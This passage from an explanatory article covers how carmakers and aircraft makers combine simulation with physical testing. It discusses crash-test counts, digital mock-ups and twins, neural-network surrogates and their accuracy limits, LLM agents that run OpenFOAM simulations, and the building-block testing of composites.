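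Thomke offers three possible explanations. The savings may have come too late for the survey to record, which would fit Karmann and BMW, as both were cutting prototypes in the following decade. New safety rules may have required more testing, and carmakers would then have needed even more prototypes without simulation. Finally, engineers who had spent decades learning from physical cars didn't trust simulation. When managers paid for more simulations to save money, some teams built extra prototypes to check the results. Thomke thinks the engineers' doubts were justified in some fields, but that much of the money spent on these extra prototypes in crash work was wasted.

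Mercedes-Benz ran more than 50 physical crash tests for the first A-Class, in 1996, according to a company archive caption, and more than 100 for a new C-Class, according to a press kit (Mercedes-Benz, 2007). An E-Class introduced in 2009 took over 150 crash tests and over 17,000 simulations, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Mercedes-Benz marks 50 years since crash testing first car*. For an entirely new model, Mercedes-Benz (2019) reports about 150 crash tests and up to 15,000 simulations.

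These cars differ in size and "more than 50" is vague, so the series doesn't prove that testing increased. But it shows no fall, even though the company went from about 200 simulations a year in the early 1990s to more than 50,000 in 2010. Ford crashed far fewer cars for the B-MAX, 40, but also ran far fewer simulations, about 5,000. Even so, the figures from Ford, Mercedes-Benz and TECOSIM all work out to between 100 and about 200 simulations per physical crash, compared with two or three in TECOSIM's figures for 1992.

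Regulation explains much of this. TECOSIM counts fewer than ten sets of crash rules in 1992 and more than 60 worldwide today, covering front, side and rear impacts as well as roof crush. If physical tests had increased at the same rate, a new car would now need about 600. That figure is probably too high, since some rules overlap and others don't require crashing a whole car, but it suggests that simulation saved carmakers a lot of extra tests. Volkswagen's former head of vehicle safety, Markus Biewendt, gave the same explanation in a 2021 interview, republished as *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing* by Keysight, which supplies crash software to Volkswagen. Biewendt said Volkswagen had eliminated some prototypes, but the number and complexity of the crash cases had grown, and simulation let the company handle them "with the same amount of testing".

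Many of the remaining tests are also done to meet legal, safety-rating or company requirements rather than to compare designs. TECOSIM says that carmakers run them mainly because the law requires it, and Germany's authorities have only begun to accept simulations instead. The 150 tests at Mercedes-Benz cover official approval, consumer safety ratings and the company's own requirements, such as dropping a car on its roof. In 2021 Volkswagen said it aimed to stop all hardware testing during development, even of individual airbags, and to keep only the release tests before a car goes on sale.

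### The Bolt

General Motors came close to this with the 2027 Chevrolet Bolt. It had discontinued the small electric car after the 2023 model year, then decided to bring it back quickly. According to Edelstein's *How GM Used Virtual Crash Testing To Bring Back the Chevy Bolt* (2026), engineers made "drastic" changes to the front structure and altered the interior in ways that could have interfered with the airbags. New regulations had also come into force since GM last crash-tested the car, so the new version needed a full set of crash tests. GM did nearly all of them on a computer, which saved about two dozen pre-production cars. It crashed a real car only for the final test required for approval.

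GM had an unusual incentive to use simulation because it was moving the Bolt's assembly line from Michigan to Kansas and could hardly get bodies for prototypes. The chief engineer, Jeremy Short, says he would choose simulation even for a conventional programme. But the Bolt was a revision of an existing car and still shares a lot with it, and GM already had crash results for the older version. BMW's first car without crash prototypes, the 6 Series Gran Coupé, was also a four-door version of an existing coupé. Karmann's engineers had made the same distinction in 2007 between variants and completely new designs. Two dozen cars is also far fewer than the 150 crash tests at Mercedes-Benz for an entirely new model.

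In the late 2000s, BMW began changing its development process to do without early crash tests. According to its software supplier SIMULIA, in *Predictive Crashworthiness Simulation in a Virtual Design Process without Hardware Testing*, engineers using the new process got their first physical crash results only after the company had made the tools for series production. With no earlier crash tests to calibrate their models against, they relied more on tests of individual parts.

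### Welds, cracks and airbags

Some of the most important events in a crash happen on a scale smaller than one element. A car body has thousands of spot welds, each only a few millimetres across, and the heat of welding changes the steel around them. Crash models usually represent such a weld as a connection that breaks at a certain load, rather than calculating how it tears. Engineers have to measure that load for different steels and thicknesses, and for welds pulled straight apart or sheared sideways. Mercedes-Benz ran more than 9,000 component tests to describe its spot welds.

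Cracks in the sheet metal raise a similar problem, but they also depend on how the metal was formed. Stamping a flat sheet into a door pillar stretches some areas, making them thinner and harder, so they tear at a different point from the original sheet. According to Dassault Systèmes, BMW first simulates the stamping of certain parts, then transfers the results to the crash model.

Simulating an airbag requires modelling gas as well as structure. The gas leaves its generator at up to eight times the speed of sound, according to Biewendt, and has to unfold a tightly packed bag whose layers rub against one another. Older models represented airbags very coarsely. In a side impact, the bag must also get between the passenger and the door as the door moves inwards, so a small error in the simulated unfolding or door movement can put the bag in the wrong place.

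Small mechanisms can also be hard to simulate. In 2011, Mercedes-Benz gave the behaviour of door locks and "fuel density" as examples of what simulation couldn't yet handle. The second is probably a mistranslation for whether the fuel system leaks. After a real crash test, the company checks for leaks by turning the whole wreck through 360 degrees, according to its *Technology centre for vehicle safety*.

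Even a perfect model would not match every test, because two nominally identical cars don't crash in exactly the same way. Steel thickness, weld quality and impact speed all vary slightly. Usually this makes little difference, but a compressed rail may be about equally likely to buckle left or right, and a tiny variation can decide which. The rail then hits different parts, and the two crashes diverge. Two runs of the same simulation can also diverge if they use different numbers of processors, because the computer adds up the forces in a different order and rounds them differently.

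This scatter makes validation harder. When a simulation disagrees with a single crash test, engineers can't immediately tell whether the model is wrong or the car was unusual, and crashing ten more cars would be very expensive. They can instead vary the thicknesses and speeds over many simulated runs and look for designs that fold the same way each time. Biewendt called understanding this scatter, and making the car's behaviour robust against it, one of the most important tasks in crash development.

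### A car without crash prototypes

Magna Steyr, an Austrian company that develops and builds cars for other brands, tested parts to try to make up for the lack of crash prototypes. *A Novel Virtual Development Process for Side Impact at Magna Steyr*, presented in 2007 by Eichberger, Michbronn and colleagues, describes a project that had to release parts and production tools based on simulations. Earlier projects had gone through one or more generations of prototypes. If the simulations were wrong, the company would have to alter finished tools and might have to delay the start of production.

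The team checked its model in stages, starting with materials and joints, for instance by pulling and shearing spot welds, and then moving to larger assemblies. The airbag supplier filmed bags unfolding and compared the footage with the simulation millisecond by millisecond, then struck inflated bags to measure how they absorbed energy.

No prototype parts existed for the door trim, which the passenger's ribs hit in a side crash. The engineers found a similar trim on another car of the same brand, fired blocks shaped like a dummy's ribs, abdomen and pelvis at it, and simulated the same test. The simulated and measured results didn't agree well. The engineers had mounted the trim on a complete door, so the play in the door lock and the bending of the metal behind the trim affected the measurement. The team carried on because the simulation was at least plausible and the two trims behaved similarly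 in it.

In the third stage, the engineers used a sled test, which reproduces a side impact without a whole car. One sled carried the seat and dummy, and another drove a door into them at the speed the full-car simulation had predicted. The measured rib deflections came somewhat later than predicted, partly because of a faulty timing sensor, but their maximum values were close enough.

Then Magna Steyr crashed pre-production cars. The cars met the safety requirements, but the side of the body moved inwards at noticeably different speeds from those in the simulation. The engineers traced the difference partly to an inadequate model of the crash barrier, a block of metal honeycomb on the front of the striking trolley. The material models for aluminium and high-strength steel were also inadequate and left out some effects of stamping and heat. In addition, the simulation couldn't realistically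 predict when spot welds and other joints would fail.

The sled could not have revealed these errors, because the engineers had set its door to move as the simulation predicted. It could only check what happened to the dummy for a given door movement. Eichberger and colleagues call the process effective because the car met its requirements, but it did so partly because the design tolerated an inaccurate prediction. They recommend that future projects also strike a section of the side structure, which would require prototypes of some sheet metal parts.

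## Digital mock-ups and digital twins

A digital twin tracks one particular car or aircraft as it ages, whereas a crash model applies to every car built to the same design. Many organisations use the term "digital twin" more loosely. According to Defense Advancement's *U.S. Air Force to Develop Digital Twin of F-16 Aircraft*, the Air Force hired a university institute to take apart and scan two F-16s and build an adjustable 3D model of the aircraft without its engine. The model could help the Air Force replace parts that suppliers no longer make, but it is a digital mock-up unless someone keeps updating it with data from a particular F-16.

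The term "digital twin" came out of planning work at NASA around 2010. The National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), reserve it for a model that takes in data from its physical counterpart, makes predictions and informs decisions about that counterpart. Several experts told their committee that no agreed definition exists.

A hydraulic pipe in an aircraft wing shows how a twin differs from three other things that often share its name:

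| | What goes in | A decision that comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital mock-up | Shape and position of every part | Move the pipe, because it runs through a bracket |
| Simulation model | Shapes, material properties and loads | Use a thicker pipe, because this one would burst |
| Digital thread | Linked requirements, designs, test results, production and repair records | Recall the aircraft whose pipes came from a faulty batch |
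| Digital twin | A model, plus measurements and records from one aircraft | Replace the pipe on this aircraft at its next overhaul |

The digital thread is a shared record that is difficult to maintain. *A Holistic Digital Twin for Service Life Extension Programs* (Gomez-Escalonilla, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem at Airbus Defence and Space. Almost every manufacturer has developed between five and ten systems for identifying the zones of an airframe, so a repair report and a strength calculation may use different names for the same spot.

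A good digital thread can reduce the need for physical tests. When engineers build a more detailed model of an old aircraft, they can check it against the original strength test if someone kept the data. *Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution* (Babish, 2023) reports that the US Air Force has avoided significant testing costs this way, although finding the old results took more work than it should have.

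### Checking that parts fit

Boeing 777 engineers placed every part in one shared coordinate system. They began with simple blocks that reserved space and refined these in stages until the models were good enough to manufacture from. Glende reports that each designer had to share the current model frequently and check it for collisions. A separate group examined whole zones of the aircraft, with five formal reviews in two years.

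To find a collision, software calculates whether two solids occupy any of the same space. According to Boeing, its viewing program could load 15,000 solids at once, which makes about 112 million pairs. Checking each pair in detail would take too long, so programs of this kind usually draw a simple box around each solid and compare the boxes first. They compare the actual shapes only where two boxes overlap. Engineers can also check access by moving a part along the path a mechanic would use to remove it and looking for anything in the way.

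The digital mock-up could replace the physical one completely because fit depends on geometry. The software needs no turbulence model or measured breaking load for a spot weld. The digital version also stays current, whereas a workshop has to rebuild a wooden mock-up after each design change. Dassault Aviation also developed the Falcon 7X business jet without physical mock-ups, according to AIN's *Dassault’s ‘digital factory’ streamlines production* (2009).

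However, the software compares the shapes designers intended, and real parts vary from them. Two pipes drawn four millimetres apart will touch if each sits two millimetres too close to the other. Machine Design's *Boeing plans virtual everything before 7E7 rollout* (2003) quotes a Boeing manager, Kevin Fowler, as saying that about 20 per cent of the hydraulic tubes in the first 777 fuselage "encountered some interference". On the next aircraft, a new version of the 737, only two tubes did. Fowler promised none on the future 787. The check also fails when teams work from mismatched models, as happened with the wiring of the Airbus A380.

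A Boeing process engineer told PBS, in *airplane production evolves with new technology*, that the company had used computer animation earlier but sometimes still didn't discover until the parts were in the factory that one wouldn't fit or that a mechanic couldn't reach it.

*Boeing 777*, a case study that draws on Boeing's magazine, reports that engineering change requests on the 777 fell by 90 per cent, from 6,000 to 600. That is at the top of the range Glende gave for changes and fitting problems. Both figures come from Boeing, and the digital mock-up was probably not the only cause. Boeing also put designers, factory planners, suppliers and airline staff into joint teams, which should have reduced changes even without the mock-up.

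### Testing the software before the car exists

A modern car also depends on control software, and engineers used to need a physical car to test it. Co-simulation lets them start testing earlier by connecting the software to a simulated vehicle, which control engineers call the plant, and running the two together.

In a simulation of anti-lock brakes, for example, the vehicle model calculates how fast each wheel is turning and passes the speeds to the control software, as sensors would in a real car. When the software detects that a wheel is about to lock, it signals for less pressure on that brake. The vehicle model applies the new pressure, calculates the car's motion over the next millisecond or so, and sends back new wheel speeds. A wheel can lock within a fraction of a second, so if the two exchange data too rarely, the software reacts to old wheel speeds and the result can be badly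 wrong.

GM uses co-simulation for vehicle handling, heat management and the tuning of engines and motors, among other things (GM, 2026). The controller is also virtual, so engineers can begin work before either the car or its electronics exist. GM presents this as a way to speed up development but gives no figure for the time saved. It adds that "physical testing remains essential".

The intermediate step is a hardware-in-the-loop rig. Engineers connect the real electronic controller to a computer that imitates the rest of the car, including the electrical signals from the sensors. The rig can reveal faults that a purely virtual test may miss, such as a processor that is too slow or a message that arrives late. Engineers can also cut a sensor wire at a simulated 200 kilometres per hour without endangering anyone.

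A rig like this has to run in real time because the controller doesn't pause while the model computes. If the model works in steps of one millisecond, the computer must finish each step within a millisecond, which rules out very detailed physics. A crash simulation that needs 30 hours to calculate a tenth of a second runs about a million times too slowly. Rigs therefore use simplified models, which engineers have to check against a more detailed simulation or a real vehicle. If the simulated tyres grip ice better than real ones do, the brake software may pass every test on the rig and still fail on a frozen road.

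Boeing's laboratory for the 777 was a very large version of such a rig. Glende describes production generators, wiring, electronics and cockpit parts, arranged roughly as they would be in the aircraft. Computers simulated the aircraft's motion, the weather and the mechanical systems, and test pilots treated each test as a real flight. Boeing could find electronic faults this way before the first flight, but only after building much of the aircraft's electrical equipment.

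### One aircraft's remaining life

The best-established use of twins in aviation is tracking metal fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. The US Air Force assumes every critical spot in an airframe already contains a small flaw. Engineers calculate how many flight hours it would take for such a flaw to grow into a dangerous crack, and Babish says the Air Force schedules an inspection at half that time. The calculation starts from the flying the designers expected, which a twin replaces with the flying an individual aircraft has actually done.

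Suppose a gauge on an aluminium wing measures strain, the proportion by which the metal stretches in flight. Stress is strain multiplied by the material's stiffness, about 70 gigapascals for aluminium. The designers expected a typical manoeuvre to stretch the metal by 0.10 per cent, a stress of 70 megapascals. The gauge on this aircraft shows 0.12 per cent, or 84 megapascals, perhaps because its crews fly low and turn hard.

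A standard formula, the Paris law, gives the growth of a crack in each load cycle:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of cycles, Δσ is the range of stress in each cycle and Y depends on the shape of the part. Laboratory tests on the material give C and m. For aluminium alloys m is around 3, so the crack's growth rate is roughly proportional to the cube of the stress range. If that range is 20 per cent higher than planned, the crack grows about 1.73 times (1.2³) as fast.

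If the flaw would have taken 8,000 hours to become dangerous in the expected use, the first inspection was due at 4,000. After 1,000 hours in the air, this aircraft has used up the equivalent of 1,728. That leaves 2,272 of the planned hours, which it will use up in about 1,315 real ones. The twin therefore moves the inspection forward from 4,000 flight hours to about 2,300. For a gently flown aircraft with stresses 20 per cent below plan, the same calculation moves it back to about 7,800. (This simplifies a little, because a higher stress also makes a shorter crack dangerous.)

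If inspectors then find a crack, its measured length replaces the assumed one. If they find nothing, the engineers start again from the largest crack the inspectors could have missed.

*Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes property data from behaviour data. A measured crack length is property data, which engineers can enter directly into the model. A strain reading is behaviour data, and engineers have to work backwards through the model to infer damage from it. This is harder because a damaged wing, a heavier load or a faulty gauge may all produce the same reading.

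*From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a digital twin that works backward from measurements to the structural state of a drone with a wingspan of about 3.7 metres. The twin compares readings from strain gauges on the right wing with a library of 25 structural states, covering damage in two regions. If the readings indicate damage, the twin can lower the load allowed on the drone's wing.

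Many older aircraft have no sensors that a twin can use. For these, Airbus estimates the loads from records of flights, hours and types of mission. It tracks between 200 and 1,200 critical locations on each aircraft, depending on the type, and operators can use the results to plan inspections or to move an aircraft to a less demanding base. Airbus calls this system a "Fatigue Digital Equivalent" and reserves "Fatigue Digital Twin" for the last of four planned stages, which involves unsolved problems in physics and computing.

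The Air Force's safety record suggests that managing cracks this way works. Babish reports that structural failures destroy about three aircraft per ten million flight hours, roughly a tenth of all non-combat losses. But Babish credits this record to the whole approach to cracks that the Air Force adopted in the 1970s, so the figure doesn't show how much tracking individual aircraft contributes.

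### The first prototype

In all these examples, the aircraft exists before its twin. Airbus does create a digital model of the certified design, but Gomez-Escalonilla and colleagues note that this model "has no physical counterpart". The company makes individual copies of it only once it starts delivering aircraft. A twin can't remove the need for a first prototype, because until engineers build one, they have nothing to measure and must rely on a simulation with its usual weaknesses.

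A digital twin may reduce later testing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *B-52 Bomber* (2026) that companies have used a twin to simulate overloading an industrial motor drive, which would have destroyed the physical prototype. Babish notes that engineers also use flight records from aircraft in service to estimate the loads on a new design. This works best when the new aircraft will fly much like the old ones.

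Even GAO doesn't always distinguish digital twins from ordinary simulation models. It argues that a twin of a new radome (the cover over a radar antenna) for the B-52 bomber could have revealed design flaws earlier. If nobody had yet built that radome, the "twin" would have been a simulation model by GAO's own definition.

### What vendors and auditors report

Claims about the benefits of digital twins come mostly from people who sell or buy them. In December 2025 an aerospace industry group concluded that the value of digital twins and digital threads was "real and substantial", according to Digital Engineering 24/7's *Aerospace PLM Action Group Validates Digital Twin Investments* (2025). A Boeing engineer led the project. The group based its conclusion on demonstrations by seven suppliers, but found that their products varied widely in maturity.

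Independent assessments are more cautious. The National Academies found that many of the most advanced twins were custom-made, needed a lot of expertise and were hard to apply to other problems. Significant gaps remained before the US military could adopt the Airframe Digital Twin, an Air Force research project on aircraft structures. The Academies expected that simulations could reduce physical testing by helping engineers choose test conditions and sensor positions, but reported no measured reduction.

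*Weapon Systems Testing* (GAO, December 2025) found that the Pentagon's plans called for more use of digital twins, but its binding policies mostly didn't require them. Under those policies, testers had to consider twins for developmental testing in only some software programmes. None of the eight weapons programmes GAO reviewed had planned to use digital twins or digital threads for repeated rounds of testing during development, although GAO had chosen them partly because they seemed likely to use modern tools.

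Part of the problem was access to the models, which the contractor usually owns. Air Force testers said they had sometimes waited an extra year while officials negotiated for models and data. Aviation Week's *Boeing's Digital-Design New Airliner Plan Faces Long Road Ahead* credits the T-7A trainer's digital design process with an 80 per cent cut in assembly time, but GAO found no provision for timely access in the trainer's strategy.

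The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In March 2026, GAO still listed all 13 as open, with some policy changes planned for as late as January 2028. GAO found that the programmes it reviewed were hardly using twins for testing. It didn't show how much time twins would save, and didn't supply the estimate of costs and savings that the Pentagon had asked for.

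The B-52 audit found a similar pattern in July 2026. Of 13 programmes to modernise the bomber, only the engine replacement had adopted digital engineering tools to any notable extent, and it planned a digital thread but no twin. Officials on the radar programme said a twin would be too difficult and costly, largely because the radar's hardware design was 20 years old.

The engine programme did benefit from ordinary digital models. In June 2023, wind-tunnel tests showed that air was entering the new engines unevenly, which could have made their fans stall in flight. Officials said that digital models helped them redesign the inlet and gave them confidence in the new shape. Physical tests confirmed the new design in June 2025.

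## AI models that approximate simulations

A surrogate model is a statistical approximation of a detailed simulation, now usually a neural network, trained on the simulation's results. It is meant to shorten the hours or days that engineers wait for the simulation. It can predict in seconds how a new design will behave, as long as the design resembles those in its training data.

### Learning from 150 crashes

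Nabian, Chavare and colleagues (2025), in *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*, trained neural networks to approximate simulations of frontal crashes. Chavare works at General Motors and the others at the chip company NVIDIA. They took a simplified car body and varied the thickness of 33 front-end parts by up to 20 per cent either way. They used a conventional crash program to simulate 150 of these designs hitting a rigid barrier at 56 kilometres per hour. They trained the networks on 90 per cent of the simulated crashes, used 5 per cent to monitor the training, and tested the networks on the remaining seven or eight.

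With a trained network, an engineer can let a search program try thousands of thickness combinations. The winner then needs a full simulation, because a search through many candidates also selects for errors. Suppose 10,000 designs all have exactly the same drag, and the surrogate's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The design with the lowest predicted drag will seem nearly 4 per cent better than average, purely by luck. (Similar designs tend to share errors, so the effect is usually smaller in practice.)

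The more accurate of the two architectures in the study was Transolver, a variant of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. A standard transformer compares every element of its input with every other. For a body with 400,000 nodes, that would take 160 billion comparisons in each layer. Transolver instead learns to sort the nodes into a small number of groups that behave alike, 128 in this case. Each layer works in four steps:

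1. For each node i, the network has a list of numbers xᵢ, based on things like the node's position and the thickness of the metal. From these it calculates weights wᵢⱼ, which express how strongly the node belongs to each group j and add up to one.
2. It summarises each group as a weighted average of its nodes, zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ.
3. It compares the 128 summaries with one another, which takes only about 16,000 comparisons, and updates them. This is how a folding front rail can affect the predicted movement of the firewall.
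4. It passes the updated summaries back to the nodes, using the same weights.

After six layers, the network outputs an acceleration for every node. The node's next position is then calculated with the same formula that explicit crash programs use. The surrogate's time steps are about 6 milliseconds, some 3,000 times as long as the steps of about 2 microseconds that a conventional program needs for this body's 10-millimetre elements. It can take such long steps because it has learned from finished simulations what usually happens over that interval. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so errors build up. The researchers reduced this build-up by training the network on sequences of its own predictions.

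The predicted displacements followed the simulation closely, but the velocities were less accurate and the accelerations even less so. Nabian and colleagues suspect this is because the training penalised only errors in position. Small position errors can also produce large acceleration errors. If a predicted position is alternately 1 millimetre too far forward and 1 millimetre too far back at successive 6-millisecond steps, the acceleration is wrong by about 11 g. This is a serious weakness in a crash model because acceleration is a major cause of injury. The network also can't represent tearing metal, and the researchers say it doesn't yet match the accuracy of a full simulation.

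### When a surrogate pays for itself

Let c be the computing time for one simulation, N the number of training simulations, T the time to train the network, and s the time for one surrogate prediction. Examining D designs takes Dc by simulation and Nc + T + Ds with a surrogate. The surrogate is cheaper when

D > (Nc + T)/(c − s)

If training and prediction take almost no compute, a surrogate saves compute when D > N, where D is the number of designs the engineers examine and N is the number they simulated to train it.

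Running 500 training simulations of 15 hours each takes 7,500 hours of computing. If a prediction takes one minute and training time is negligible, the surrogate uses less total computing time than simulation from the 501st design onward. For 10,000 designs, simulation would take 150,000 hours and the surrogate about 7,670, roughly a twentieth as much. Simulating the best 20 designs in full at the end would add another 300 hours. Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait, so a company that can run 50 at once would finish the training set in about six days.

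Training can take a significant amount of time. The 150 simulations in the GM and NVIDIA study took about ten minutes each, or 25 hours in total. The researchers then trained each main network for 8,000 passes through the data, at around 110 seconds per pass on eight high-end graphics processors, or about ten days. In that time the crash program could have simulated almost 1,500 more designs, so the break-even point was roughly 1,600 designs instead of 150. This comparison is rough because training and simulation ran on different hardware. If each simulation took 15 hours, the same ten days of training would add only 16 designs to the break-even point.

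Some design searches are far larger than this. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs* that GM used 300 million processor-hours on a new battery before building a cell, or about 1,000 hours per design. Simulating 5,000 of those designs to train an AI model would take less than 2 per cent of that total. Whether 5,000 would be enough depends on how much the designs vary and how accurate the predictions need to be.

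The calculation also assumes that the engineers would otherwise have simulated every design, but they might have found a good one with a few dozen well-chosen runs. And each surrogate covers a limited range of problems. One trained on frontal crashes is no use for side impacts, so BMW would have to split its 90,000 simulations for one car among many surrogates.

### From 15 hours to one minute

In June 2026, GM reported that machine learning and simulation had cut its roof-crush analysis from between 8 and 40 hours to less than five minutes, which is at least 96 times faster. The article didn't describe the method or give its accuracy.

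In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *General Motors Is Cutting Its Development Cycles in Half* (2026), Jason Fischer, who heads virtual integration engineering at GM, said that a front-end crash simulation used to take 15 hours of computing and now takes less than a minute with AI. The magazine describes the AI method as "based on probabilities". The same comparison had appeared about two weeks earlier in the headline of Ars Technica's *From 15 hours to one minute* (2026), an interview with GM's chief product officer, Sterling Anderson. Gosselin's *GM mise sur la simulation assistée par IA* (2026) summarises Anderson's example as structural analyses in general, so the link to front crashes seems to come from Fischer.

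Fischer didn't say how closely the one-minute result matches the 15-hour simulation or a real crash. The study by Nabian and colleagues shows what such a method can do, but its simulations took ten minutes rather than 15 hours, and nothing indicates that GM's engineers use the study's network. A one-minute prediction could be very useful for rejecting bad designs even if it were too inaccurate to approve a good one.

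GM's airflow surrogate predicts drag in about 60 seconds, compared with up to 60 hours for a conventional simulation, according to Gosselin. GM (2026) says that a round between designers and engineers used to take about two weeks. Even a 60-hour simulation would account for less than a fifth of that. Much of the rest presumably went to handing the design over and waiting, and designers had often changed the car's surface by the time the results arrived. Now a designer and an aerodynamicist can adjust a roofline together and see the effect on drag, so a good part of the time saved comes from removing the handover. The saving is for one design decision, not for the development of a whole car.

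### Unfamiliar shapes

*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 neural-network surrogates using a public collection of about 8,000 simulated cars. On 1,154 cars it hadn't trained on, the best network's typical error in surface pressure was 13.6 per cent of the typical pressure. It took about 30 milliseconds per prediction.

Errors in total drag can be much smaller than errors in local pressure, because the local errors partly cancel when added up over the surface. *Ground-Wing* (2026) reports that the best of six networks had average errors of 0.85 per cent in lift and 0.89 per cent in drag on simulated wings close to the ground. That is accurate enough to identify large improvements, but engineers late in a project may be looking for gains smaller than 1 per cent. The networks were also less accurate outside the range of their training data.

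On the car benchmark, Transolver's pressure error was 15 per cent when the training data included all body styles. When the researchers trained it without one style and then tested it on that style, the error was 17 per cent for notchbacks (cars with a separate boot), 24 per cent for estates and 49 per cent for fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. Most of the cars in the collection are fastbacks, so leaving them out also made the training set much smaller, which may explain some of the increase for that style.

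Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, ran a harder test using five separate collections of simulations. Their two best surrogates were trained on a collection of variations on one notchback, where their pressure errors were about 4 per cent. On the other four collections, the errors ranged from 73 to 127 per cent; predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100 per cent. The collections also differed in software, turbulence model, scale and air speed, so unfamiliar shapes were only part of the cause.

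After further training on ten simulations from a new collection, the errors fell to between 8 and 26 per cent. But the original training often gave no advantage, because across all five surrogates in the main test, the pre-trained network beat an untrained one given the same ten simulations in only 17 of 40 comparisons. The extra training also made the surrogates worse at their original task. In one case the error on that task rose from 4 to 35 per cent, although mixing in some of the old simulations limited the rise to about 10 per cent. For now, a carmaker that moves to a very different type of vehicle will probably have to pay for much of a new training set.

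Surrogates for aircraft have a similar weakness near stall. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) uses 1,800 large-eddy simulations of an aircraft with its flaps and slats extended. Networks stayed almost as accurate as usual for flap settings beyond those in the training data, but they made severe errors when extrapolating to new angles of attack or to stall. Engineers who want a surrogate to predict stall therefore have to include simulations of stall in its training data.

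Crashes may be even harder to approximate because, as *CarCrashNet* (2026) points out, the outcome depends on the order of events and on small differences between cars. If a rail may buckle either left or right, a network trained to minimise average squared error will tend to predict something in between, which may never happen in any car.

### What physical data can correct

All these benchmarks compare surrogates with simulations. A surrogate's prediction can be wrong because it differs from the simulation or because the simulation differs from reality. More training simulations reduce only the first error. For example, a surrogate that perfectly reproduced the results of a RANS program would predict the same false patches of separated flow behind slat brackets. Testing it on more simulations from that program wouldn't reveal the mistake.

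*A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) describes an attempt to correct the second error. The researchers trained a surrogate on 2,300 simulations of a standard NASA airliner shape. It reproduced over 99 per cent of the variation in the simulated forces, but didn't match wind-tunnel measurements. They then trained a second network on the difference, using measurements from a wind-tunnel model coated with paint whose brightness depends on air pressure. The paint gives a measurement at nearly every point it covers, so even a few tunnel runs supply a lot of data.

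A correction like this can remove errors that recur under similar conditions. Applying it to a very different wing assumes the simulation will be wrong there in the same way, and only another physical test can confirm that. The correction will also reproduce errors in the measurements, such as the effect of the tunnel walls. Crash tests supply much less data, because a carmaker spreads perhaps 150 of them over many types of impact.

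### Agents that run simulations

Engineers also spend time preparing simulations, and AI agents based on language models can do some of this work. Researchers mostly test them on OpenFOAM, a free airflow program controlled by text files. Given a description of a problem, the agent writes the files that define the mesh, the fluid and the conditions at the edges of the flow. It then starts the program and, if the run fails, reads the error log, changes the files and tries again. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (2025) describes an agent that also submits jobs to a computing cluster and produces images of the results.

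Reported success rates for these agents vary widely. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, reports that one OpenFOAM agent had 100 per cent success in more than 450 test cases. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) cites another, ChatCFD, that completed 82.1 per cent of its runs but scored 68.1 per cent for getting the physics right. ChatCFD's 315 test cases were mostly tutorial examples or altered versions of existing cases, which are probably easier than a new industrial problem. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and definitions of success differ. Most of these agents date from 2025, and language models have improved a lot since.

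A completed run can still be wrong, because some mistakes produce no error message. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (2026) found that an agent could handle two-dimensional flow around a single obstacle, and that error logs helped it fix failed runs. The agent had more difficulty with unnoticed errors, such as a mesh that doesn't represent the obstacle properly. The program can then finish normally and produce a plausible picture of the wrong flow. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore score agents separately on finishing the run, numerical soundness and delivering the quantity the user asked for.

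*A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026) divides the work differently, with engineers inspecting the mesh and judging the physical assumptions while agents edit files, run commands and diagnose routine faults. After engineers reviewed one case, the same set-up ran on 140 variants of the shape. That is about as many simulations as the GM and NVIDIA researchers used to train their crash surrogates, so agents could also help generate training data. Any mistake the engineers missed in the first case would be repeated in all 140 variants.

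## The testing pyramid and the statistics of material strength

Any simulation of a structure needs figures for its material's strength. Engineers still can't calculate those figures reliably for carbon-fibre composites, which form the wings of recent large airliners such as the Boeing 787. So they break thousands of small samples, called coupons, then test fewer and larger pieces, and finally load a whole airframe. Engineers call this sequence the building-block approach and usually draw it as a pyramid. Simulation has made more progress at the upper levels than at the bottom, where the tests measure how much the material varies.

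A composite part starts as thin sheets of carbon fibre in plastic resin. Workers or machines stack these sheets, called plies, with the fibres running in different directions, and cure the stack under heat into a solid laminate. The factory therefore makes the material and the part at the same time, and a mistake in curing can weaken both. A laminate can also fail in many ways, such as fibres snapping, the resin between them cracking, or plies peeling apart. This variety is perhaps the main reason for the testing pyramid, according to *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter of the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-3F.

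### From coupon to wing

In a composite wing, long strips called stringers stiffen the skin, beams called spars run along the wing's length, and ribs run across it. An airliner's tail surfaces have much the same layout. Boeing used composites for the main structure of the 777's tail, but not its wing. *Composite Materials Strength Determination Within the Current Certification Methodology for Aircraft Structures* (Feraboli, 2009) gives the number of tests for the tail, which the table sorts into five levels. Boeing counted coupons and elements together, and details and subcomponents together, so the split within each pair is approximate.

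| Level | Examples for a wing | Tests for the 777's tail | What engineers try to predict | What they do if the test disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupons | Flat strips, with or without a hole | About 4,600 | Little at first, since these tests supply the basic figures | Look for a fault in the batch, the curing or the test, or accept a lower strength |
| Elements | A bolted joint, a stringer pulled off the skin | About 3,500 | How one feature fails, and at what load | Adjust the formula for that feature |
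| Details | A rib with a cut-out, a major splice | About 250 | Where stress concentrates in a realistic shape | Change the shape or refine the model |
| Subcomponents | A spar, a panel with several stringers | About 50 | How load passes between parts and around damage | Change the design or the analysis, and repeat lower-level tests if necessary |
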